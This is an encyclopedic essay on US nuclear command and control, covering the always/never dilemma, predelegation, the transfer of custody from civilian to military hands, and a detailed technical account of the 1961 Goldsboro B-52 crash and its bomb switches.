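# Nuclear command-and-control accidents and the limits of weapons obeying their owners

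## What it means for a nuclear weapon to obey

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules, equipment and communications through which a state looks after its nuclear weapons and, if it decides to, fires them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States built the first in 1945 and dropped two that August, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used one in war since. States keep them mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack through the threat of devastating retaliation.

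For deterrence to work, a nuclear weapon has to go off whenever its owner orders it, even after an attack has wrecked the capital. At all other times it must not go off, even in a burning aircraft or in the hands of a mutinous officer. Steps that serve one of these requirements tend to hurt the other. Arceneaux gives the example of assembly in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*. A state that fears a surprise attack may keep its weapons assembled and ready to fire, which also makes accidents and misuse easier. If it is more worried about misuse, it may store them in parts, but an enemy may then destroy them before anyone can put them together.

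The usual name for this conflict is the always/never dilemma. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the term to the political scientist Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) studied civilian control of American nuclear weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser brought it to a wider public in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American weapons accidents. Newsday's review quotes the book's description of an ideal weapon, which "would always detonate when it was supposed to" and never when it wasn't. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, people inside the American programme speak of the "always/never rule". "Rule" suggests that an organisation can comply, whereas Feaver's "dilemma" implies that it has to choose how far to fall short on each side.

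In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe a "trilemma" in which the third demand is elected civilians' desire for far tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others. Some measures that secure civilian control worsen the conflict between "always" and "never".

### How a bomb goes off

When a neutron strikes certain heavy atoms, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, they split and release energy and more neutrons. With enough of the material in one place, the splitting becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) defines critical mass as the smallest amount that can support such a reaction under specified conditions. The nuclear core of an implosion weapon, called the pit, contains less than that. A layer of ordinary high explosive surrounds the pit and, when it detonates on all sides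 at once, compresses it until a runaway chain reaction can occur. A hydrogen bomb uses an explosion of this kind to set off a second, much larger one.

A weapon therefore contains two explosives, and an accident can set off the ordinary one without the nuclear one. If fire or impact detonates the high explosive at a single point, it compresses the core unevenly. The blast may kill people nearby and scatter plutonium, but in a weapon with one-point safety it produces almost no nuclear yield. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires the chance of such a detonation producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT to be below one in a million. The historian of science Alex Wellerstein points out in *The final switch* (2013) that not every American design had this property.

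The more alarming route is through the weapon's own electrical system, where one-point safety does not help because the system detonates the explosive on all sides, as it would in war. The system works in three steps. Arming readies the weapon so that a later signal can operate the firing system. Fuzing sets the moment of firing, using devices such as timers, switches that respond to air pressure and therefore to altitude, or a switch that closes when the bomb hits the ground. Firing sends electrical energy to the detonators. The system responds differently to a crash and an attack only if its switches do, so a good deal depends on which conditions close them.

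### Four kinds of control

A president who announces that the country's nuclear weapons are under control may mean any of four things.

In the plainest sense, a nuclear weapon obeys if it does not go off by itself. This is nuclear safety, protection against accidental detonation in a crash, a fire or an electrical fault. The Department of Defense distinguishes safety, which concerns how things fail, from reliability, which concerns what must work. Safety features must work in an accident whether or not anybody is there to help, so designers rely more on passive barriers than on active equipment.

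A president who says a weapon obeys may also mean that people cannot use it without authority. This is called use control, and it covers guards, procedures and devices such as the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to use a weapon from the physical ability to use it, a distinction central to much of the history. In most nuclear-armed states, authority sits much higher in the chain of command than ability does. A bomber crew may be fully able to drop its bomb without having any right to do so. The two-person rule, which requires two people to agree on any step involving a weapon, narrows that gap by splitting the ability between them.

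A sane and loyal commander can still break the rules. Arceneaux counts it as unauthorised use when a commander fires during a crisis, without asking, because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. Officials do not promise perfect prevention either, since the Department of Defense manual defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen.

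Making a nuclear weapon safe from accidents does not by itself prevent unauthorized use. A bomb that would not detonate in any fire might still work for anyone who flipped the right switches. Use controls don't guarantee safety either, because a crash could send current around even an excellent lock and detonate the bomb.

Even if every weapon is inert until a lawful order arrives and every officer is loyal, a leader may order a launch because of a false report of incoming missiles. Control therefore also requires that leaders decide on true information. Paul Davis, a former Pentagon official and long-time analyst at the RAND Corporation, makes this a separate requirement in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* (2019). He writes that a launch decision has to be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorised, and that most of the engineering effort has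 gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. The four official American standards for nuclear weapon systems fit that description. They cover accidents, deliberate unauthorised acts, inadvertent launch or release, and physical security. An order based on a false alarm could satisfy all four, though a safety manual may be the wrong place to look for a standard on the quality of warnings.

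The last meaning of obedience is that leaders can hold back, or stop what they have started. Launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles on evidence of an incoming attack before it lands, makes this hard because it leaves leaders only minutes to weigh even true information, and a ballistic missile cannot be recalled once fired. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, argues for giving the president the option to delay a response. Davis goes further and thinks the United States could reasonably wait many hours before answering a surprise nuclear attack. This is contestable, since the case for speed has always been that the communications needed for a reply might not last that long.

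Safety and use control restrain the weapon and the people who handle it. An owner could perfect both and still start a nuclear war by mistake, because neither restrains a leader who is misinformed or in a hurry.

### Who is able to fire, and when

Deterrence between nuclear states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to survive an enemy's first attack and reply with nuclear weapons. An enemy can try to remove this ability by destroying the weapons or by decapitation, which means attacking the leaders or their links to the forces. Decapitation leaves the weapons intact, but nobody can order their use. An owner therefore wants positive control, the assurance that an authorised order will reach the weapons and take effect. The owner also wants negative control, the assurance that no weapon will be launched or detonated without such an order, to prevent accidents and misuse.

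Feaver sorted command systems by which assurance they favour. Under assertive command, political leaders keep both the decision and the physical means of use for as long as they can. Under delegative command, lower-ranking officers hold the weapons and can use them. In the political scientist Vipin Narang's terms, an assertive system "fails safe" when contact with the capital is lost, because the weapons stay unusable, while a delegative system "fails deadly", because officers can still use them.

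But Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), also argues that the two categories mislead if treated as fixed. Someone in uniform has to fire the weapon, so every state hands over the ability to launch at some point, but states differ in when. Britain hands it over in peacetime, since its missile submarines carry everything their crews need to launch. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear attack. Narang guesses that Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would hand over launch ability early in a crisis, for fear that its communications would not survive Indian attacks. If so, anyone who inspected Pakistan's arrangements in peacetime would badly misjudge the danger in a war. Most of these states keep such arrangements secret, so the evidence is thin and any one of them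 may be misclassified.

Predelegation, the delegative answer to decapitation, gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the leader cannot be reached. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1957. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior American commanders held the authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. There are respectable arguments for predelegation. With it, killing the president no longer disarms the country. It costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive every kind of attack. It is also lawful, because the written instructions stand in for the order that the president would have given, and in principle the president takes the authority back as soon as contact returns.

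A coded lock cannot keep a commander from using the weapons if the plan assumes that nobody will be left to send the code. Control then depends entirely on the commander's integrity and reading of the instructions. General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Feaver and Geers also doubt that taking back a commander's authority to use the weapons would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis.

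### The dilemma in numbers

The trade-off can be calculated for a hypothetical bomb whose firing circuit has three switches in series, so that current flows only if all three close. Each switch has a 0.01 probability of closing wrongly in a crash and a 0.01 probability of failing to close when a real order comes. We assume for now that the switches behave independently.

The bomb fires by accident only if all three switches close wrongly, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The Department of Defense sets the same limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation in any one credible accident. But the bomb fires on command only if all three switches work, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.970, so about 3% of ordered firings fail. Other arrangements of the same switches give different trade-offs between these two risks.

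| Arrangement | Fires in a crash | Fails when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three switches, all must close | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| Three switches, any one is enough | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three switches, any two are enough | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

The arrangement in the bottom row is both safer and more reliable than the single switch. An owner can improve safety and reliability together by using more parts or better ones, but three switches of this quality cannot reach one in a million in both columns. Most owners would presumably prefer the second row, because a state can make up for a 3% failure rate by building more weapons, though each extra weapon is one more that can crash.

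The earlier estimate assumed that the three switches close independently in a crash. Suppose instead that one crash in a thousand sends a surge down a cable they share and closes them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance that the bomb fires in a crash becomes 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001), or about 0.001001. That is about a thousand times the earlier estimate, and the surge accounts for 99.9% of it. A fourth switch on the same cable hardly changes the risk, and it raises the share of failed orders from about 3% to about 4%. A fourth switch that the surge cannot close raises failed orders by the same amount but cuts the accident risk to about one in 100,000.

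Wellerstein recounts that the breakup of a single bomber at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 set off most of the arming steps in one of its bombs. Modern American weapons carry two independent safety switches that respond to different signals, so that a flaw in one should leave the other in place. A person has to supply one signal, and the other usually comes from sensors that recognise the weapon's path to its target. It is hard to know when the list of common causes, which could defeat both switches at once, is complete. An engineer can measure the 0.01 chance that a switch fails by testing switches on a bench. The 0.001 chance of a common cause depends on accidents that nobody may have imagined yet, and an owner who has only the bench results will believe the one-in-a-million estimate.

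The same arithmetic applies to people. Two officers who must both turn a key are like two switches in series, but multiplying their error rates is valid only if their errors are independent, and they aren't if both officers are reading the same message. Predelegation has this problem built in. Feaver and Geers observe that a commander who can give a valid order when the president is out of reach must also be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. A single bad decision by that commander could then pass every later check. Lewis and Tertrais mention an American submarine captain who would insist on confirmation and a reason before obeying an unexpected launch order in peacetime. Such caution makes a false order less likely to be carried out, but it also makes it more likely that a genuine order will be carried out too late.

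## From separate cores to assembled bombs on alert, 1945 to 1960

For about the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States met the "never" half of the dilemma by storing the nuclear cores of its bombs apart from the high explosive. A civilian agency held most of the cores. A bomb without its core can burn or blow up, but it cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and a bomber crew cannot use it at short notice.

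### Civilian custody

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman forbade any further atomic attack without his explicit authority. Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making* that Truman at first enforced this order by not giving the military any bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave production and custody of nuclear weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and allowed the president to transfer weapons to the armed forces when national defence required it.

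The early arsenal fell well short of the "always" requirement, that weapons work whenever their owners order their use. In April 1947 the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), all of them were in pieces and no competent teams existed to assemble them. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch.

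In July 1948, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin and American bombers going to Europe without atomic bombs, the military formally asked Truman for custody of the bombs. The first reason listed in the record of that session, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), was that whoever had to deliver the bomb should also hold it. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organisation, had already argued in more detail that divided control might leave something essential undone through confusion, and that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain.

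Truman sided with the AEC. The technical objection did not last long, since by 1950 about 500 military personnel and only 11 AEC employees were running one of the main storage sites. Wellerstein concludes from Lilienthal's journals that Lilienthal also objected because he thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb.

### How separation worked

Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes from experience how crews and technicians prepared these bombs. Stevens prepared nuclear weapons in the army before becoming a safety engineer at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed their electrical systems. In the early bombs, the crew fitted the core in the bomb bay after take-off, which took about half an hour. Later models had a mechanism that inserted it automatically in flight. The batteries needed charging from an outside supply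 and lasted less than a month once inside the bomb, so technicians installed them only when preparing for a strike. In peacetime, a bomb normally had neither a core nor a power supply, so nobody worried much about its wiring.

In 1952 or 1953, Stevens saw an army technician test a training bomb containing dummy explosive. A reading showed that battery power had reached the circuit too early, so the technician pulled the arming plug to make the bomb safe. This fired the detonators, because it removed a voltage that had kept a vacuum tube in the firing circuit from conducting. In a real bomb, the detonators would have set off hundreds of pounds of high explosive and killed everyone in the bunker.

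Crashes could set off the explosive too. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) lists two bomber crashes in 1950, in Ohio and California, in which the explosive detonated. Los Alamos later calculated that some of the early bombs were not one-point safe. With a core inside, the chance of a nuclear yield from such a blast would have been well above what later rules allow.

### Custody passes to the military

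Civilian custody depended on keeping cores separate from bombs, because an agency can hold back a core only if it is removable. Both arrangements ended in stages. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950, Truman let the military keep bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The cores were to follow by fast aircraft. In April 1951 Truman transferred a small number of complete weapons to the military for deployment to Guam, and told the AEC's chairman only after deciding. In 1953 President Eisenhower released cores to match the bombs already on ships and at bases where the United States needed no other government's consent.

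From 1955, the AEC kept custody of weapons sent out to bases and ships only if their yield was above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, objected in 1956 that this was unworkable. The core had to go into the insertion mechanism before the bomb went into the aircraft, so a crew that had loaded its bomb early had to unload it to fit the core. Wilson added that a civilian custodian aboard a warship, even in disguise, might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. The AEC agreed to let military officers act as its custodians, which made civilian custody largely nominal.

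A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in handing over the weapons that the AEC still held. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military if a senior commander declared a defence emergency, and in February 1959 he gave the military every weapon already at its bases. By Wellerstein's count, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953, and the AEC held all but a few dozen. In 1961 the country had about 18,000, and the military held 90% of them. No single decision produced this change. The AEC sent the White House a history of the dispute in 1961, which *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* called a "rather poor way of saying" that the commission apparently wanted to keep custody.

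### Why the core moved inside

Sandia Corporation traced the end of storing cores separately from bombs to three developments that began for different reasons. Two were the sealed-pit weapon and the "wooden bomb". A sealed-pit weapon has its core permanently inside the explosive and uses nuclear material more efficiently. The first American warhead of this kind entered full production in January 1957. The wooden bomb got its name because troops could in principle store it with no more care than a piece of wood. It needed almost no maintenance, which relieved the heavy burden that the growing stockpile placed on manpower, training and equipment. Wooden bombs used thermal batteries, whose dry chemicals are inert until an electrical pulse heats them. These batteries keep indefinitely and give power at once.

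Third, the armed forces began to keep a large part of the stockpile on alert, ready for use within minutes, because Soviet progress in bombers and missiles had reduced how much warning of an attack the United States could expect.

| Period | Where the core was | Time to prepare a strike | Main peacetime protection against a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s | Stored apart | Many hours | Separation |
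| Early 1950s | Stored apart, with automatic insertion in flight | A few hours or less | Separation |
| From the mid-1950s | Sealed inside | Minutes | One-point safety and arming switches |

Once the core stayed inside the weapon, a crash or a wiring fault of the kind Stevens had seen could in principle cause a nuclear explosion. One-point safety dealt with part of the problem. It assumes that an accident will set off the high explosive at only one place. Designers accepted that two places were possible but judged the chance too small to count. The electrical system remained a risk, so the laboratories required at least two independent signals to arm a weapon.

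Some designs were one-point safe only because of an added mechanical device. Los Alamos had earlier filled the hollow of one bomb's core with inert material, which the crew could remove only in flight. If an accident triggered such a device too soon, a blast starting at a single point might produce a nuclear yield, so designers had to protect the device as well as the arming circuit.

The electrical protection relied heavily on the arm/safe switch, in which a small 28-volt motor opened or closed the contacts. Stevens recalls that Sandia's managers were slow to recognise the switch as a safety component. The older bombs with removable cores also stayed in service. Sandia Corporation judged them very safe under the conditions of their own day but less safe than the newer bombs when on alert, because crews could not keep the cores separate and also be ready in minutes.

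### What officials heard in 1958

Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, an optimistic account of weapons safety. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, neither American knew that sealed-pit weapons, a new design with new safety problems, were entering the arsenal. Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, pointed out that their statements did not cover these weapons. He warned that if the high explosive detonated in a crash, it would scatter plutonium beyond the area the blast endangered, and the authorities might have to evacuate people and clean up the ground.

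In early 1958 the Joint Chiefs wrote that safety controls had reduced the risk of an inadvertent detonation to a "negligible factor". They cited four separate mechanisms that all had to operate before a weapon could go off. That August an officer briefing Eisenhower on bomber operations with the new weapons said that, given proper safety controls, the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation "approaches zero".

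The Joint Chiefs and the briefer were talking about a nuclear explosion, while Strauss was worried about a conventional explosion that spread plutonium, so their statements do not contradict his. Conventional explosions did spread plutonium in Spain and Greenland in the following decade, but no American weapon has ever detonated at full scale by accident. However, the briefer's figure held only with "proper safety controls", and it was uncertain whether a crash might defeat several of those controls at once.

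Others were less confident that year. George Vest, a political adviser at the US European Command, wrote in March that accidents would naturally increase as more nuclear weapons arrived in Western Europe. A bomber had recently caught fire at an air base in Morocco, and its bomb had burned. In October Iklé (1958), in the RAND study *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed new devices on the weapons themselves to guard against both dangers.

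### The Sandia survey and General Power's reply

In February 1959 Sandia completed a survey of weapon safety, apparently drafted by Carl Carlson, a young physicist there. Carlson called the sealed-pit weapon a "new species." He collected accident data from the armed services, which were reluctant to supply it. The survey put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error.

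The exclusion matters because even rare human errors could account for most of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure applies to one weapon for one year. The United States had 12,305 weapons in 1959, so the chance of a spontaneous detonation somewhere in the stockpile would be about one in 8,000 a year. Now suppose that human error adds a chance of only one in a million per weapon per year. The yearly chance for the stockpile rises to about one in 80, and spontaneous failures account for only 1% of it. Nobody knew the real figure for human error. In its 1961 follow-up to the survey, Sandia Corporation called human behaviour "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety".

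Carlson's survey also covered human causes, including "overzealous" officers, sabotage and psychotic acts, and Carlson considered remedies such as a war-peace switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. But as long as the military wanted weapons at high readiness, Carlson wrote, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", and designers had to compromise somewhat on safety to have useful weapons at all. Carlson feared an accident partly because the public reaction might force the United States to reduce its readiness and, worse, because somebody might mistake the explosion for the start of a nuclear war.

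The 1961 follow-up dealt separately with fires, crashes and other outside causes. Sandia Corporation concluded that the chance of one of these triggering a weapon was relatively small but could "never be assumed to be negligible". This differed greatly from what the Joint Chiefs had written three years earlier.

General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor as head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, approached the same trade-off with more concern for readiness. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff on 27 February 1959, he asked for "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". He considered an accidental detonation "extremely remote" because he trusted the cockpit controls and the two-person rule.

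This was a serious argument, because SAC existed to answer a surprise attack. A safety device that delayed a crew or caused a bomb to fail over its target would weaken the threat that was supposed to prevent the attack, and a nuclear war would kill vastly more people than one accidental explosion. Carlson also accepted that safety had to be balanced against readiness. But Power's case looks overconfident about the risk of accidents, since cockpit controls and a second crew member offer little protection once an aircraft is breaking up. Some of Power's practical complaints were sound, though. Power disliked the lanyards that pulled out the bombs' safing pins, and in the Goldsboro crash of 1961 these lanyards pulled the pins by accident.

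Sandia Corporation also questioned whether the balance was as fixed as Power had implied in his letter. Designers could sometimes add safety while barely reducing readiness, and a safer weapon might make a higher state of alert tolerable.

### Permission in advance

Bombers on alert could leave within minutes, but they still needed an order. Eisenhower turned to predelegation, giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, in case an attack on Washington left nobody to give that order. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he authorised air defence forces in 1956 to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers, then approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions to senior commanders in late 1959.

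The conditions depended on the target. Commanders could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire, without consulting the president, because those weapons would explode high in the atmosphere or at sea. In other cases, the National Security Archive reports, a commander first had to make every effort to reach the president that did not endanger the command's survival. If Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and the president could not be reached, the head of SAC could order an attack on Soviet territory. If they had struck only American forces abroad, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against the Soviet Union itself.

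Eisenhower worked closely on the wording of the instructions. Burr (2001) describes a June 1958 meeting where Eisenhower objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The text still left commanders a good deal of discretion because, as Burr notes, it drew no clear line between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun those forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear ones.

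In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor issued new ones, so the authority stayed in place. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's book, attributes this to Kennedy's fear that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing at the Department of Defense. The National Security Archive calls it a tacit reaffirmation, which may be too definite a term for what Blair describes as vacillation. Power commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Blair writes that he had no doubt he was entitled to send the launch order if he lost communication with Kennedy.

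In January 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told other officials that a commander with this authority might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. Carlson had feared much the same confusion in 1959, and predelegation meant that a confused commander might be able to start a war. McNamara concluded that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions that were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

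## The Goldsboro crash and the end of airborne alert, 1961 to 1968

A surprise attack could destroy bombers parked at a base, however quickly their crews could reach them. From September 1958, SAC therefore kept some B-52s in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard, a practice called airborne alert. At first, one bomb wing launched a loaded aircraft every six hours. By mid-January 1961, twelve took off each day, on flights so long that tankers had to refuel them in the air. They carried sealed-pit weapons, so if a bomber crashed, only one-point safety and the arming switches would prevent a nuclear explosion.

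### The night of 24 January 1961

Around midnight on 23 January 1961, a B-52 from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina was refuelling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (H. D. Bickelman, 1961), written by Sandia's engineer on the team that flew in from New Mexico the next day, describes what followed. Controllers told the pilot to stay over the sea and burn off fuel. The leak then became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot turned for the base and was rehearsing the landing at about 10,000 feet, a normal check in such cases, when the wing failed and the aircraft went out of control.

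Five of the eight crew members survived. They reported that both bombs were still aboard when they left and that all the switches were in their normal, safe positions. The empty aircraft broke up at about 9,000 feet and scattered wreckage along a mile and a half of farmland north of Goldsboro.

Both of the B-52's bombs fell out. They were Mark 39s, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The safety rules for these flights required a sealed lock on the bomb rack, seals on the cockpit arming switches and safing pins in the bombs. As far as anyone could establish, the crew had followed all of these rules.

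### Inside the first bomb

In an attack, a Mark 39 armed itself in stages as it fell. Rods connected it to the aircraft, and the safing pins kept the rods from sliding out. Before dropping the bomb, a crew member pulled the pins from the cockpit with a lanyard. At Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft pulled them out. Bickelman found the first bomb's pin holes undamaged and concluded that the pins had come out lengthwise, much as they would have if the crew had pulled them.

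The bomb then dropped from its rack and left the rods behind. This triggered the Bisch generator, a small device that produced a single electrical pulse. The pulse started a low-voltage battery and a timer, and the parachute opened. A pressure switch closed once the bomb had fallen far enough, and current from the battery reached the arm/safe switch.

That switch was on "safe", so the current stopped there and the firing unit stayed disconnected from the bomb's high-voltage battery. In an attack, the current would have gone on to operate another switch, which connects the two.

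The rest of the sequence went ahead anyway. The timer, meant to give the bomber time to get clear, ran for its full 42 seconds and started the high-voltage battery. The bomb came down under its parachute, and its nose sank about 18 inches into sandy soil. The impact crushed the contact switch in the nose, which sent the signal to fire, but the firing unit had no charge to release. A bomb disposal team took the weapon apart before the investigators arrived.

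Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, correctly writes that the arm/safe switch prevented the firing signal from reaching the explosives, but it did so by interrupting the sequence earlier, while the bomb was still in the air. The difference matters when counting safeguards. Investigators found two switches on "safe" inside the first bomb, but the second would have closed automatically if the first had, so the two amounted to only one barrier in this accident.

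### Why the second bomb was not close

The other bomb left the aircraft at a lower altitude, and its parachute never opened. It hit the ground at high speed and made a crater five feet deep and nine feet across, so people at the site thought its high explosive had gone off. Bickelman examined the parts, which diggers recovered about 15 feet down, and ruled this out from their position. The official summary reprinted in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) also records no explosion. But in a 1987 Sandia review of weapon safety, quoted by Wellerstein, the engineer R. N. Brodie wrote that the explosive detonated on impact. Brodie may have been repeating the original guess.

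When the diggers reached the arm/safe switch, its indicator pointed to "arm". Jack ReVelle, a bomb disposal officer at the site, still remembered a sergeant announcing this half a century later. A representative of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered why the bomb had been a dud. Examination of the switch showed that the shock of landing had turned the indicator and torn the moving parts away from the contacts, which had apparently never reached the "arm" position.

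This bomb would not have detonated even with its switch properly set to "arm", because the fall was too short. The timer had run for only 12 to 15 of its 42 seconds when the bomb hit the ground, so the high-voltage battery had not started. Bickelman estimated from the timer that the bomb had left its rack at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. This roughly matches the distance an object dropped from rest would fall without air resistance, about 2,300 feet in 12 seconds and 3,600 feet in 15. To give the timer its full 42 seconds without a parachute, a crew had to release a Mark 39 from at least 35,000 feet, nearly four times the height at which this aircraft broke up.

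The "arm" reading has misled careful people. When the National Security Archive published a Sandia analysis of the crash in June 2014, its editor first thought the second bomb had come closer to detonating, then corrected this two days later after hearing from Schlosser. In the corrected commentary, the editor still treats the second bomb as a warning that an impact could operate the arming mechanism. That seems too strong for this case, since the impact moved the indicator but wrecked the contacts, though nobody could have promised that every impact that moved the indicator would also wreck the contacts.

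Crews dug about 50 feet into waterlogged ground without finding the bomb's second stage, which contained uranium. The Air Force bought an easement that prohibits digging there without permission.

### One switch with several names

Some of the confusion about what saved the first bomb comes from the names of the switches. Four switches mattered for each bomb, two in the aircraft and two in the bomb itself.

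| Switch | Where it was | What it did | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-380 | Cockpit | Required a second crew member to agree to arming | Readiness switch, war-peace switch |
| T-249 | Navigator's compartment | Sent the bomb a 28-volt signal to arm | Aircraft monitor and control unit |
| MC-772 | Inside the bomb | Passed current onward only when on "arm" | Arm/safe, ready/safe or pre-arming switch |
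| MC-788 | Inside the bomb | Connected the high-voltage battery to the firing unit | High-voltage or rotary safing switch |

The MC-772 switch stopped the current, although the National Security Archive credits "the T-249 Arm/Safe switch" with preventing the explosion. The T-249 was a control box in the aircraft, and the investigators could not establish its setting from the burnt parts they found. Bickelman called it a logical assumption, given the condition of the bombs, that both aircraft switches had been on "safe".

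The T-380 was a recent addition. Safety experts had considered it "too easy to arm a bomb" with the T-249 alone, according to a National Security Archive document collection (2022). The new switch applied the two-person rule to arming, but it could not stop stray current from entering the wiring between the cockpit and the bomb.

### What the engineers and McNamara made of it

Bickelman wrote in February 1961 that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner" and that the arm/safe switch, "the primary safing device", had prevented the first bomb from operating fully. Two Sandia colleagues, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, agreed that the switch had worked, but according to the National Security Archive, they worried about the lanyards that had pulled out the pins.

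They urged the Air Force to speed up a modification already under way, which replaced the MC-772 with a switch that would also keep the low-voltage battery from starting while the bomb was on "safe". Officials had approved the change in January 1960, a year before the crash, but neither bomb at Goldsboro had it. The Air Force then took unmodified bombs of this type off deployment until technicians had modified them.

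Within weeks, in March 1961, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs modified with the new switch. The low-voltage battery in one of them started even though the switch was on "safe". Investigators suspected that the impact had caused a short circuit, which let the generator's pulse bypass the switch. That battery could not set off the bomb alone, but the crash had apparently created an electrical path that was not in the design.

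McNamara was far more alarmed than Bickelman. At a January 1963 meeting where he argued against predelegation, he described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which, according to the notes that Wellerstein reproduces, "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The phrase is a reasonable description of the danger at Goldsboro, since a live wire touching the arming wire could have turned the MC-772, but nothing in the technical reports shows that two wires nearly touched there. It fits the Texas accident less well. Schlosser identifies that accident as a bomber crash near Abilene in which the high explosive detonated without a nuclear yield.

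In October 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, checked a popular account of the accident in a memo entitled "Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". Jones found major errors in the account but still judged that the danger had been real. By Jones's count the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had defeated three, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones considered it credible that a mid-air breakup could short a live wire to the arming line. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, Jones concluded that the Mark 39 lacked "adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

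One of the errors Jones corrected was the yield. In 1962 the physicist Ralph Lapp had described a single bomb of 24 megatons, perhaps confusing it with a much larger American weapon, and the figure continued to circulate after the correction. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* gives both bombs 24 megatons and places the crash in Greensboro, a location error that also appears in the title of de Montmollin and Hoagland's analysis. The one full-yield test of this warhead produced 3.8 megatons. The bomb was set to explode on the ground, which produces heavy fallout, and Wellerstein estimates that lethal levels could have covered nearly a thousand square miles.

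Brodie's 1987 review focused on the wire leading to this kind of switch. The wire might be tens of feet long, and any 28-volt supply could operate the switch. Brodie asked how anyone could argue that a severe accident would never put 28 volts on the wire. Brodie concluded that the first bomb would have detonated if its switch had moved to "arm" by mistake before the breakup.

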